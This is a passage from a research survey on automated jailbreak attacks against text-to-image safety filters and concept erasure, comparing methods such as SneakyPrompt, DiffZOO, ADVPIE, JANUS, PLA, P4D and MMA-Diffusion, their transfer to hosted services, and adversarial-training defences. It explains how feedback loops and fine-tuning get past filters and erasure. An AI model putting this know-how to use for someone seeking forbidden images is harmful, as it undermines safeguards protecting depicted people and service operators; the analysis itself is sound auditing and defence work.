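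The published step sizes make the problem worse. Dang and colleagues draw δ at a scale of about 0.00001. A weight is a probability, so a shift that small changes the drawn prompt only about once in 50,000 draws. With the step sizes as published, the two queries in a pair nearly always carry the same prompt, or prompts that differ only because they were drawn separately. The difference in loss is then mostly chance, and dividing it by a tiny number magnifies it. It is unclear how much useful signal would remain.

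The control, DiffZOO-Lite, produces as many prompts as DiffZOO but chooses the synonyms at random and never updates the weights. The table gives average success rates over six versions of Stable Diffusion with different concept-removal methods.

| Prompts | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| original, unmodified | 21% | 6% |
| random synonyms (DiffZOO-Lite) | 50% | 80% |
| synonyms chosen with feedback (DiffZOO) | 58% | 93% |

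Random replacement accounted for most of the improvement, about 29 of the 37 points for nudity and 74 of the 88 for violence. Feedback added the rest, a useful gain but much smaller than a comparison with the original prompts suggests. In a smaller test on stability.ai's model and DALL·E 2, with 20 prompts for each type of content, the random version beat the full method in three of four comparisons.

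### Steering a language model

A large language model can write whole new sentences, whereas a synonym list can only change a prompt word by word. What the model learns from one sentence may also carry over to others with a similar meaning. Scores can influence the model through the examples in its context, its next-token probabilities, or its weights.

FLIRT, by Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, adapts a language model through its context, without changing its weights. The model reads a few example prompts and writes another in the same style. If the resulting image scores well, the new prompt can join the examples, so the model imitates it in later prompts.

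Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* that FLIRT scores only how harmful the image is, so its search often drifts towards prompts that openly ask for harmful content. This makes it of little use for finding harmless-looking prompts.

The ADVPIE method scores the text as well as the image. A judge model that processes both images and text evaluates each separately, giving it a label of safe or unsafe, a harmfulness score from −1 to 1, a violation category and a written explanation. The language model that proposes prompts receives this feedback along with the best prompts so far and a comparison of the last two attempts.

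ADVPIE also adjusts the proposer's choice of tokens directly. It first combines the two scores:

s = 0.8 · s_image − 0.2 · s_text.

Suppose two prompts both produce images that score 0.9. If the first prompt looks harmless and its text scores −0.5, then s = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. If the second is explicit and its text scores 0.8, then s = 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56, so the harmless-looking prompt gets the higher score.

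Every token in the prompt receives this score, and ADVPIE keeps a running average s̄ for each token over all the prompts that contained it. When the language model next chooses a token, ADVPIE changes the token's raw score ℓ (its logit) to

ℓ′ = ℓ + α · s̄ · σ / (1 + βn).

Here σ is the spread of the logits at that step, α sets the strength of the adjustment, and n appears to count how often the token has already come up. The division by 1 + βn applies only when s̄ is positive, and it stops the search from repeating the same successful words.

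This is a crude way to assign credit, since a word like "the" gets the same score as the word that made the difference. Averaging over many prompts should reduce the problem but won't remove it for rare tokens. Ma and colleagues also take a refusal as a sign that the prompt was too explicit and lower the scores of its tokens. That seems right when a prompt filter caused the refusal. If the image checker caused it, the text may have been fine, and ADVPIE would be lowering those scores by mistake.

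In tests on one content category and one safety-trained model, the full method succeeded with 38% of prompts. The rate fell to 25% without the token adjustment and 27% without the structured feedback. Removing only the guidance from past scores, which includes the list of the best earlier prompts, lowered it to 22%, worse than removing all the feedback. The drops were similar in size when measured with LLaVA Guard, a separate classifier not used to steer the search. The success rate also rose over about the first 250 rounds, which independent guessing can't explain.

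AutoPrompt, by Liu and colleagues, uses the feedback to update the weights of a language model that writes a suffix for an ordinary prompt. During the search phase, it builds the suffix by beam search. It samples k possible first tokens, has the target draw an image for each version, and keeps the best b. It then samples k continuations of each, scores all k·b versions, and again keeps the best b, until the suffix reaches its full length. With k = 4 and b = 2, every token after the first requires eight images.

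The score combines an image's CLIP similarity to a sample of unsafe pictures, its similarity to a list of unsafe words, and a penalty for unreadable text. In the second phase, AutoPrompt fine-tunes the language model on the best suffixes, then returns to the search. The trained model can write a suffix for a new request without searching again, whereas SneakyPrompt and DiffZOO start each search from scratch.

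In the AutoPrompt paper, Liu and colleagues add a short fixed phrase to every prompt during training to help the language model. They also tested that phrase alone, with no search or fine-tuning. It came within seven percentage points of the full method in three of eight combinations of model and content, and trailed by 11 to 64 points in the other five. Without the phrase, the full search and fine-tuning beat the phrase alone in only two of the eight. Feedback therefore helped in most cases, but it depended heavily on a hint that people had supplied.

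### Scoring the real output

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, argue that a stand-in objective, such as closeness to a target embedding, limits the methods that rely on it. A loop can score the outcome itself. Their reward for a prompt p is built on

C(p) · S(p),

where C is 1 if the prompt and image pass the safeguards and 0 if they don't, and S is a classifier's score for how harmful the image is. An easy pass with a harmless image earns almost nothing, and so does a prompt whose harmful image the checker blocks. The full reward adds a term that encourages variety among the prompts.

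JANUS still uses a stand-in loss in its first stage. This stage fits two probability distributions over token choices, one centred on the forbidden request and the other on a copy with the explicit words removed. It maximizes cosine similarity between embeddings, much as the methods in the previous section do, and doesn't query the target. The second stage uses feedback, but only to set a single number α, the share of prompts to draw from the first distribution.

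The update works as follows. Write N_t(p) for the probability of a prompt under the forbidden distribution and N_c(p) for its probability under the clean one. Each sampled prompt pushes α by its reward times

(N_t(p) − N_c(p)) / (α·N_t(p) + (1 − α)·N_c(p)).

Suppose α is 0.5. One prompt has N_t = 0.03 and N_c = 0.01, so its fraction is 0.02/0.02 = 1. Another has these values reversed, so its fraction is −1. Leaving aside the variety term, suppose the first earns a reward of 0.8 and the second 0.3. The average push is then (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.25, and α rises. If filters start blocking the prompts from the forbidden side, their rewards fall to zero and α falls again.

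A search over one number can make progress with far fewer scores than a search over a whole vocabulary, but it can't find anything outside the two distributions it started with. Zheng and colleagues offer a weak proof that mixing preserves meaning. It shows that the mixture's expected similarity to the request is at least that of the less similar distribution, which is true of any weighted average. If the two distributions have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, the proof guarantees only 0.3.

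To test whether real feedback helps, they replaced the harmfulness score with a fixed reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the success rate with eight images per prompt fell from 44.5% to 32.3%. On DALL·E 3 it fell from 1.39% to 0.89%, but that drop means little, because the same full method scored 3.39% on DALL·E 3 in the paper's main comparison. The difference between 1.39% and 3.39% is four times the size of the drop.

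In the other test, they held α at various fixed values, and none did as well as the learned version. This is slightly puzzling, since the learned policy is also one number. The most natural explanation is that the best value differs between requests, and feedback lets the method adapt.

Neither test directly compares a stand-in loss with real feedback, because the fixed-reward version was still an online search. SneakyPrompt comes closer by also testing a version that computes its reward from text embeddings alone and contacts the target only to check whether a prompt passes. This version needed about 2.2 online queries instead of 9.5 and got past the checker 96% of the time instead of 100%, but its images were clearly further from the intended ones. The two versions also had different limits on fragment length and number of attempts, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

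### Where PLA's gradients come from

Lyu, Liu and colleagues, in *PLA*, describe their method as gradient-based training for black-box models, which sounds like a contradiction. In PLA, a small trainable encoder combines a random prompt with information from the embedding of the forbidden request. Its output goes into a pretrained language model, BERT or T5, which writes the adversarial prompt. The target draws an image, and the loss adds two terms:

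L = [1 − cos(request, image)] + [1 − cos(reference image, image)].

The reference image comes from a separate open model without safeguards, which the attacker runs on the original request.

Much of this looks like embedding optimization, and PLA does use public encoders and an unprotected model. But the gradient that trains the encoder doesn't come from the target's weights, or from a copy of them. PLA estimates it from pairs of queries, as DiffZOO does:

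g = [L(ω + cΔ) − L(ω − cΔ)] / 2cΔ,

where ω stands for all the encoder's parameters, Δ is a random direction and c is the size of the step. PLA is therefore a feedback loop. Its gradient describes how the target responded to prompts, and it can include the effect of safeguards the attacker has never seen.

DiffZOO changes one weight at a time, whereas PLA changes every parameter at once. To estimate each parameter's gradient, PLA divides the same difference in loss by the change in that parameter between the two queries. For example, with two parameters, Δ = (1, −1) and c = 0.1, suppose the loss is 0.5 after adding cΔ and 0.6 after subtracting it. The difference is −0.1, so the estimate is −0.5 for the first parameter and +0.5 for the second. One pair of queries gives estimates for any number of parameters, but each estimate includes the effects of the others, so the method needs many random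 directions to average out this error.

Refusals are a serious problem for this kind of estimate. A blocked prompt returns a black image, so if the system blocks both prompts in a pair, the two images are identical, the losses are equal and the estimated gradient is zero. The search then makes no progress, no matter how close either prompt came to passing.

Lyu and colleagues use two remedies. PLA carries over part of the previous gradient to keep moving in a direction that worked earlier. If the first attempts come back black, it replaces the black images with random noise so that the losses differ and the search can start. On one model, the full method succeeded with 95% of nudity prompts when it could generate four images for each. Success fell to 58% without the carried-over gradient and to 78% without the noise. The results for violence followed the same pattern.

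These effects are large, but neither remedy extracts information from a refusal. Carrying over the gradient relies on the old direction still being good, and the noise amounts to a random first step. Both keep the search going until some prompt passes.

| Method | What the score measures | How scores change the next prompt | What a refusal contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | image's similarity to the request | the policy makes rewarded fragments more likely | a small penalty; after several, another word to replace |
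| DiffZOO | classifier's verdict on the image | estimated slopes change the replacement weights | no special rule |
| ADVPIE | judge's scores for image and text | examples, written feedback and token scores | a negative score for the prompt's tokens |
| AutoPrompt | image's similarity to unsafe pictures and words | beam search, then fine-tuning | no special rule |
| JANUS | passing the safeguards times harmfulness | a policy gradient changes one mixing weight | no reward for that prompt |
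| PLA | image's similarity to the request and to a reference image | estimated gradient changes an encoder | no gradient if both prompts in a pair fail |

DiffZOO and AutoPrompt didn't need a rule for refusals because they were developed mainly on models with concept erasure or safety guidance, which return a picture every time. When Dang and colleagues turned to online services, they gave refusals as one reason for not testing the live versions directly.

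### Noise, and scorers that make mistakes

A prompt that passes once may not pass again. SneakyPrompt's successful prompts against Stable Diffusion's own checker passed only 69% of the time when Yang and colleagues reused them, because each run starts from different random noise. A loop that scores each prompt on one image can't distinguish a reliable prompt from one that passed by chance. For filters that read only the text, the reuse rate was 100%.

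The parts of a score can also conflict. When Yang and colleagues required a closer match between the image and the forbidden request, the search took more queries and the prompts it found passed less often when reused, probably because the checker blocked more of the closer images.

The scorer's errors may be the hardest problem, because a search tends to find them. Suppose the scorer wrongly labels 2% of harmless images as harmful, with independent errors, and a loop tries 40 prompts that all produce harmless images. The chance that at least one counts as a success is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, even if the loop learns nothing from the scores. A loop that does learn may make the problem worse by finding the kind of harmless image that the scorer mislabels and producing more like it.

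Dang and colleagues found that Q16's usual threshold of 0.5 gave too many false positives, so they raised it to 0.95. But they steered DiffZOO with the same kind of classifier and used Q16 to decide which violent images counted, so the 93% in the table may include some of Q16's mistakes. In ADVPIE, the same small model guides the search and is one of the judges of its success. The other judges and three human raters still ranked ADVPIE ahead of its competitors, although the humans agreed on far fewer harmful images.

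An evaluator can guard against lucky passes and scoring errors by generating new images from each successful prompt and giving them to a judge that the loop has never used.

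## Which real attackers and testers does each method fit?

A search method suits someone only if it gets them something they couldn't get more easily another way. Prompt search is therefore of little use to someone who has an open-weight model on their own machine and wants forbidden images. It is very useful to someone with the same access who wants to know, before publishing the model, whether it can still produce such images.

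### Misusing a model you can download

Someone who wants forbidden images can start by removing the filters outside the model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who developed UnlearnDiffAtk, write that these filters "can be readily disabled". This is one reason developers try to erase concepts from the weights instead.

Erasure takes more effort to undo than a filter, but prompt search is an odd way to undo it. P4D first generates the forbidden image with an unprotected model, so an attacker who can run that model has what they wanted before the search starts. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the unprotected model, but it needs a picture of the erased content. Most of the erased models in these experiments are altered copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download.

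The case is harder if a developer releases only the erased version. The attacker can then retrain it. The reason this works is easiest to see in ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), an erasure method that many of these papers attack. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser so that, when it receives the erased concept c, it predicts

ε₀(x, ∅) − η · [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅)],

where ε₀ is the original denoiser, x the noisy picture, ∅ the empty prompt and η a strength. The bracket is the same one as in the guidance formula, but with the sign reversed. Guidance exaggerates the difference that a concept makes, while ESD pushes the prediction the other way. If the original model predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for the concept, then with η = 1 the erased model learns to predict −0.1.

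Concept erasure changes how the model responds to a concept, but may leave intact much of its ability to draw it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) describes fine-tuning an erased model in the opposite direction, which brings the concept back. It concludes that methods relying on small changes to the parameters don't remove a concept permanently.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, reached a similar result on Flux, a newer family of open-weight models. They restored erased concepts by training a few megabytes of additional weights once per concept. The weights then work with any prompt. They estimate that a gradient-based prompt search on Flux can take more than 20 minutes per prompt. They have an interest in making prompt search look slow, since it competes with their own method, but anyone who wants many images will prefer to train once.

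Some defences address retraining. Kim and Qi describe IMMA, which alters a model's weights in advance so that unauthorized fine-tuning works less well. For open-weight models, this seems more relevant than resistance to strange prompts, because an attacker would probably fine-tune the model.

Prompt search makes sense for an attacker when a company hosts a publicly available model. The attacker can download a copy and search it freely, but can't alter the copy on the company's servers. Erasure is therefore a real obstacle, and a prompt found on the local copy is the natural way around it. This means attacks on erased models simulate a hosted service better than a downloaded model, even though researchers mostly run them on downloaded models.

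### Auditing a model that has supposedly forgotten

Developers checking their own models have the weights, the unprotected original and plenty of examples of the content. The circularity that makes P4D a poor tool for getting images doesn't matter to them, because they want to learn about the model rather than obtain a picture. Chin and colleagues designed P4D for this purpose. They call it a debugging tool and say that a red team's perspective differs from a potential attacker's.

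The P4D evaluation started from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a public collection of prompts that tend to produce disturbing or explicit pictures. It kept only the prompts that produced a forbidden image on an ordinary model but safe images on the protected one, so the safeguard seemed to handle every remaining prompt. P4D then modified or replaced each prompt, and the protected model generated three images from the result. If a classifier flagged any of the three, the prompt counted as a failure of the safeguard.

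The table gives the failure rates for nudity. ESD retrains the denoiser, and the other three safeguards act during sampling. For the random version, Chin and colleagues inserted arbitrary tokens where P4D inserts optimized ones.

| Safeguard | Prompts tested | Random tokens inserted | P4D tokens inserted | Both versions of P4D pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 361 | 14% | 47% | 67% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum setting | 204 | 23% | 39% | 53% |
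| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 112 | 23% | 38% | 55% |
| Negative prompt | 209 | 18% | 20% | 41% |

Against ESD, the search exposed more than three times as many failures as random tokens did, on prompts that the model had appeared to handle safely. Against the negative prompt, though, the optimized tokens did barely better than random ones. Shuffling the words of the original prompt defeated the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion 28% of the time, slightly more often than the fixed-length version of P4D did. Evaluators should probably try random tokens and shuffling first, since these need no gradients and may reveal many of the failures.

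The results in the last column look stronger partly because it allows two attempts per prompt, whereas the random column allows one. Pooling attempts also matters for audits. When Chin and colleagues ran the fixed-length version against ESD with three different prompt lengths, each length exposed failures for between 51% and 59% of the prompts, and the three together for 78%. Each search failed on many prompts where another succeeded. An audit's failure rate is therefore closer to a lower limit on how unsafe the model is than to a measurement of it, at least if the classifier's verdicts are right.

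Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran a similar audit with UnlearnDiffAtk. They used 142 nudity prompts, 756 violence prompts and 727 prompts about illegal activity, and also tested a painter's style and ordinary objects. On the nudity prompts, the attack succeeded against ESD 76% of the time. This isn't comparable with P4D's 67%, because Chin and colleagues discarded every prompt that already defeated the safeguard, while Zhang, Jia and colleagues count such prompts as successes.

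Their tests on harmless subjects show how much the attack itself contributed. Each test used 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points.

| What ESD had erased | Produced without an attack | Produced with UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| church | 14% | 60% |
| parachute | 4% | 54% |
| tench (a fish) | 2% | 36% |
| garbage truck | 2% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style, classifier's first guess | 2% | 32% |
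| Van Gogh's style, among its first three guesses | 16% | 76% |

Without the attack, only one prompt in 50 produced a garbage truck, so a tester would conclude that ESD had removed garbage trucks from the model. The attack raised that to about a quarter of the prompts. In the same test, a model treated with Forget-Me-Not, a weaker erasure method, drew churches for 52% of the prompts with no attack, so an elaborate search adds little to what a tester could learn from plain requests.

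Comparing erasure methods on objects such as churches and fish also avoids producing illegal or distressing material and makes the images easier to classify automatically. However, the results may not carry over to nudity or violence, which cover far more varied images.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) found the same pattern when it measured how often a model still reproduced a concept after erasure. ESD cut the rate from 96% to 27% under ordinary prompts, but it was 67% under adversarial prompts. For UCE, which edits the weights directly instead of training them, the rate was 19% under ordinary prompts and 37% under adversarial ones.

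These searches can test a developer's claim that a model can no longer depict something, even if no user would type the strings they produce. The claim covers every prompt, so a single odd string is enough to refute it. Chin and colleagues argue more broadly that a model shouldn't produce problematic content, however likely people are to enter the prompt. That goes too far as a guide to priorities, since a developer with limited time should first fix the failures that ordinary users meet.

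### Training against the attacks

The obvious response is to include the attack in the erasure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, call their version AdvUnlearn. It repeats two steps. First, it looks for a small change to the concept's prompt that best restores the forbidden content in the current model. Then it trains the model to suppress that altered prompt, using ESD's objective. In symbols, the second step is

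minimize L_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ · expected value of ‖ε_θ(x, c̃) − ε₀(x, c̃)‖²,

where θ stands for the weights being trained, c\* is the prompt found in the first step, and c̃ is an unrelated prompt such as "a photo of" some everyday object. The second term penalizes the model for drawing unrelated things differently from the original. Its weight γ sets how much this matters.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried the parts of this method separately and tested each version with UnlearnDiffAtk. They also measured image quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

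| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | denoiser | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training, no penalty | denoiser | 43% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | denoiser | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

In the denoiser, adversarial training alone made the model harder to attack but worsened its images, and adding the penalty repaired the images but lost most of the resistance. Training the text encoder worked much better. Plain ESD on the encoder was the hardest of all to attack, but only because it damaged the model so badly that its FID rose to 59, more than three times the original's.

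Adversarial training works elsewhere too. In *M-ErasureBench*, models erased with Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, reproduced the concept about 15% of the time whether the prompts were ordinary or adversarial. The attack's success rate fell from 36% with ESD to 2% with AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh's style, and from 60% to 6% for churches. This is a large improvement on the models that the first audits examined, so claims that text prompts easily break erased models now need to specify the erasure method.

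How much protection AdvUnlearn gives depends on who holds the weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues advertise the new encoder as a plug-in, and moving it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 reduced the attack's success there from 96% to 16%. The benefit was smaller for two models that differ more from the original. Success fell from 90% to 61% on DreamShaper and from 83% to 43% on Protogen. Because the denoiser hasn't changed, someone who has downloaded the model can undo the defence by putting the ordinary public encoder back, but a user of a hosted service can't.

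The same applies to soft-prompt attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested one that learns a new vector for the erased concept from a few pictures of it. Against AdvUnlearn, it succeeded 39% of the time for nudity and 36% for churches, compared with 21% and 6% for the text attack. The text attack's rates are the relevant ones for a service that accepts only text, but even the soft-prompt rates understate the risk of an open release.

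More recent work has moved towards tests that don't rely on text. *VisualErase* (2026) observes that defences trained on adversarial prompts, such as AdvUnlearn and STEREO, still base their resistance on the prompts or embeddings associated with the concept. Probes that bypass the text may therefore find a concept the defence hid. In one such probe, an unerased model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. Another adds noise to the picture partway through generation.

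*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports results for both probes on objects and styles. A classifier recognized the erased concept in 43% of images from the model treated with UCE and in 21% to 37% for variants of ESD. For the paper's own method, the rate was 9% on the first probe and 7% on the second. That method also kept 81% accuracy on unrelated concepts, while STEREO fell to about 52%. Resistance to the probes therefore still comes with some loss of accuracy on unrelated concepts, a trade-off that *AEGIS* (2026), another proposed defence, also describes. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites probing studies as evidence that many erasure methods leave traces of the concept.

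Not all of these recoveries prove that the erased model retains the concept. If the unerased model has already produced the outline of a church when the erased model takes over, the erased model may only need to sharpen it. The noise probe avoids this problem because it doesn't use the unerased model.

An auditor should choose tests according to how the developer plans to release the model. For a hosted service, the auditor needs to know whether any text can bring the removed content back, and a search such as UnlearnDiffAtk tests that fairly directly. For a downloadable model, the auditor should also fine-tune it, replace its components and use probes that bypass the text. A model that passes every prompt test could still generate the removed content after brief retraining.

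### Searching from outside a service

An outsider sees only images and refusals, not gradients, and usually knows nothing about the filters. The company can change the filters at any time, which may break a prompt that worked before. It can also limit requests, charge for each image and close accounts that trigger too many refusals.

Query loops were designed for this kind of access, but query limits and account closures hinder them because a loop learns from failed attempts. SneakyPrompt needed about 20 queries on average against a trained text classifier, and a service could count each refusal along the way against the account. Much of the evidence for query loops comes from models that researchers ran on their own machines, where nobody limits queries or closes accounts.

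An attacker using embedding optimization can test a million candidate prompts offline against a public encoder and send the service only the best few. The method therefore gives the service fewer failed attempts to detect than a black-box feedback loop does, even though its assumption about access is less realistic. Whether it is a practical attack on a hosted service depends on whether the prompts still work there.

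A tester who has the company's permission faces fewer of these restrictions. The company can exempt the account from limits, so a loop can run for as long as the tester's budget lasts, and it tests all the safeguards together. The company's own staff can also combine the methods. They can use the weights to search for prompts with the safeguards switched off, then run those prompts through the complete system. White-box attacks on hosted models are therefore unrealistic for outsiders but not for the people who run the service.

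### Do prompts built on a public encoder transfer?

*MMA-Diffusion* is the best-known evidence that adversarial prompts optimized on an open model can work against closed services. The attack matched embeddings using the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without the weights of the services it targeted. *MMA-Diffusion* tested 30 forbidden requests across six themes on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, with ten adversarial prompts for each request. A request counted as a success if at least one of its ten prompts got past the service's moderator and produced an image that human evaluators considered a good match. The success rate was 83.33% on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai.

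These rates correspond to 25 and 27 successes in 30 requests. With so few requests, the true rate on Midjourney could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%, so the difference between the two services means little. Splitting the results by theme reveals a more serious problem. The table shows the share of prompts that passed the moderator and the share that both passed and gave a qualifying image in four tries.

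| Theme | Requests | Midjourney: passed | Midjourney: passed with the image | Leonardo.Ai: passed | Leonardo.Ai: passed with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 5 | 22% | 4% | 64% | 38% |
| Blood | 3 | 55% | 28% | 100% | 87% |
| Horror | 9 | 70% | 41% | 100% | 86% |
| Racism | 3 | 63% | 10% | 100% | 73% |
| Politics | 5 | 66% | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Well-known people | 5 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 58% |

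Leonardo.Ai's filter checked only for explicit content at the time, according to the paper, and Midjourney didn't restrict pictures of real people. The attacks that scored 100% in the table probably had no filter to defeat. For five of the six themes on Leonardo.Ai, the test measured whether its model drew what the prompt was meant to convey, and a plain request might have worked just as well. The table doesn't include results for plain requests, which would have settled this.

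Midjourney filtered adult content most strictly, and only 4% of those prompts (two of 50) succeeded. Each request had ten prompts, so at most two of the five adult requests succeeded, if both sets of figures use the same standard. At least 23 of the 25 successes in the headline figure would then have come from themes that Midjourney filtered less strictly.

We can also use these rates to estimate the effect of suspending an account at its fifth refusal, assuming that each prompt succeeds or fails independently. On Midjourney, 39 of the 50 adult prompts met a refusal and two succeeded, so the chance of a success before the fifth refusal is 1 − (39/41)⁵, or about 22%. On Leonardo.Ai, 18 met a refusal and 19 succeeded, so the chance is 1 − (18/37)⁵, or about 97%. Such a limit can therefore stop most attackers when the filter is already strict, but does very little when the filter is weak.

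Still, prompts that the researchers had optimized on a public encoder often produced the intended picture, even though both services kept their models private. Transfer was also high on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion with different text encoders. There, 74% of the prompts succeeded in four tries, compared with 83% on the model used for the search. The researchers think that encoders trained on similar data learn similar representations. If so, transfer should be worse for targets whose encoders are less like CLIP.

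The prompts left out the names of the people they were supposed to depict, because those names were on the list of forbidden words. When an attack failed, the image often showed someone associated with the person instead, such as Barack Obama when the target was Joe Biden. The prompt's embedding was close to the right one, but a small distance in that space can separate two different people.

*MMA-Diffusion* reports testing the two services in September and November 2023. In March 2024, Chin and colleagues took prompts that had defeated all four of their protected models and tried them on three others. The prompts produced nudity in 56% of cases on SDXL, 31% on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3. These figures don't isolate the effect of a shared encoder, because Chin and colleagues had optimized the prompts through the denoiser as well as the encoder and had selected them for working on several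 models. But they do suggest that prompts transfer best to a model from the same family, less well to a service with an unknown model, and poorly to DALL·E 3, which refused some prompts and left the nudity out of most of the images it did produce.

The 31% on Midjourney looks inconsistent with the 4% in the earlier test. The two teams used different prompts and judged the images differently, and Midjourney may have changed its filter between the tests. Midjourney also blocked nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts in their original form. Results for the same service vary so much between studies that none of these percentages is a safe estimate of what an attacker would achieve today.

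Newer encoders are likely to make transfer harder. Flux uses T5, which learned from text alone, instead of relying on CLIP to represent a prompt. Jiang, Fan and colleagues found that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion performed poorly on Flux. To explain this, they built Ring-A-Bell's direction for nudity in both encoders from the same 50 pairs of prompts, then looked for the vocabulary words closest to it. The closest words were all related to nudity in CLIP but unrelated to it in T5. They conclude that T5 represents whole sentences, so an attack that relies on the meaning of individual words can't be transferred to T5.

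This shows less than they claim, because Ring-A-Bell fits a whole sequence of tokens, which might approach a direction that no single word does. The size of the embedding is a more straightforward obstacle. T5's output in Flux has up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, compared with 77 vectors of 768 in CLIP. That is nearly 18 times as many numbers to match, so each step of the search takes more computation.

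Attackers can download Flux, so it should be easier to attack than a service with a private encoder. If a search with access to T5's weights does poorly on Flux, prompts built on CLIP are unlikely to work on a hosted model that uses T5 or a larger language model. This is an inference, because none of the tests above compared hosted services by encoder.

Language models that moderate or rewrite prompts are a separate obstacle. In 2023, avoiding the words on a list was enough to get 22% of *MMA-Diffusion*'s adult prompts past Midjourney's moderator, but a language model that reads the whole prompt could refuse it for being unintelligible. A service can also have a language model rewrite every prompt before the image model receives it. The optimized string then never reaches the encoder, so the match between embeddings is lost. Neither transfer test was designed to examine these defences, so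 the 2023 success rates can't be assumed to apply to services that use them.

The claim that white-box attacks are unrealistic for hosted models was too strong in 2023, when an attacker could use a public encoder to produce prompts that worked on commercial services, mostly for lightly filtered themes. The claim is probably closer to the truth for a current service with a different encoder and a moderator that evaluates whole sentences. Repeating the *MMA-Diffusion* test on current services, with the plain requests as a baseline, would provide good evidence.

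### Who needs an optimizer?

In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (April 2026), simply rewording prompts by hand, without automated search or access to the models, succeeded in 49% to 74% of attempts on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and judged success partly by inspecting the images, so a stricter judge might report lower rates. The paper's text and tables also list different models as tested.

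Even if the true rates are half as high, a person who wants one forbidden picture from such a service has little reason to learn about gradients or write a feedback loop, because they can rephrase the request a few times. An optimizer is worth the effort for a less common attacker, who might want a kind of image that the service polices strictly, thousands of different prompts, or content that has been erased from a model so that ordinary descriptions no longer produce it.

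Automated search suits testers better, because they need to find many different failures and repeat the same procedure after each change to the safeguards. Hand-written prompts depend on the writer's skill and imagination, so two teams will get different results. An automated search also has blind spots, but a developer can run the same search before and after an update and compare the numbers. A sensible test of a hosted service would include both strange strings and ordinary sentences, since a filter that stops the strings may still miss the sentences.

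Researchers wrote all the prompts behind the success rates in this section, so the rates show what is possible, not what real offenders commonly use. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks* states that online communities frequently share prompt patterns that get around filters, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because a readable prompt is easy to pass on and adapt. It doesn't show that these communities avoid optimized prompts, which people can also copy and paste.

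The companies that run image services are in the best position to find out how often attackers use optimized prompts. Many of these prompts consist of fragments that no person would write, so searching the logs for improbable text would give at least a rough count. The search would miss attacks that use a language model to write natural sentences. To find those, a company would have to look for accounts that keep sending the same request, with slightly different wording after each refusal.

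## Which method succeeds more often?

*MMA-Diffusion* reports that its text attack succeeded with 83.37% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jin and colleagues measured 4.75% for the same attack on the same model in their benchmark, JailbreakDiffBench. A gap that large must come from how the two teams ran their tests. Until we know which part of the set-up caused it, neither figure is much use for comparing methods.

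### One attack, two set-ups

| | Test that gave 83.37% | Test that gave 4.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 1,000 captions, all adult content | 400 prompts, 50 for each of eight types of harm |
| Prompt filter | a list of sensitive words | GPT-4o-mini, told to label each prompt safe or unsafe |
| Image checker | none | Multihead Detector, a classifier built on CLIP |
| Judge | average of three image classifiers | GPT-4o, with people reviewing its harmful verdicts |
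| Images per prompt | four, at least one of which must be harmful | probably ten |
| Did the search allow for the filter? | yes, it excluded the listed words | the paper doesn't mention it |

The type of request probably matters least. When Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on ordinary harmful prompts, it caught 90% of the sexual ones, a higher share than in most other categories, so a benchmark limited to adult content might have been slightly harder for the attack.

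Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, can't explain the gap either. On labelled images, it recognized 86% of the harmful ones, so it would have missed some real successes, but not nearly enough to turn 83% into 5%.

The formulas in the benchmark's supplement refer to one image per prompt, but the alignment scores, the share of images that match the original request, must come from more than one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19 of MMA-Diffusion's 400 prompts passed both checks, and 58.42% of the images matched. No fraction of 19 images gives that percentage, but 111 out of 190 does. All fourteen alignment scores for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell fit ten images per passing prompt in this way. The success rates are all whole numbers of prompts out of 400, so the researchers must have reduced the ten images to one verdict per prompt, but their definitions don't explain how. The benchmark seems to have given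 the attack more attempts than the original test did.

The remaining difference is in the filters. The original test's only filter was a word list, which the search already avoided. Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker served only as one of the three judges. If it flagged any of a prompt's four images, the prompt counted as a success, although in a guarded system the checker would have blocked those images. A second judge, MHSC, appears to be the classifier that Jin and colleagues call the Multihead Detector. It flagged 75% of MMA-Diffusion's images on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *MMA-Diffusion* counts those images as successes, whereas the benchmark would count them as failures.

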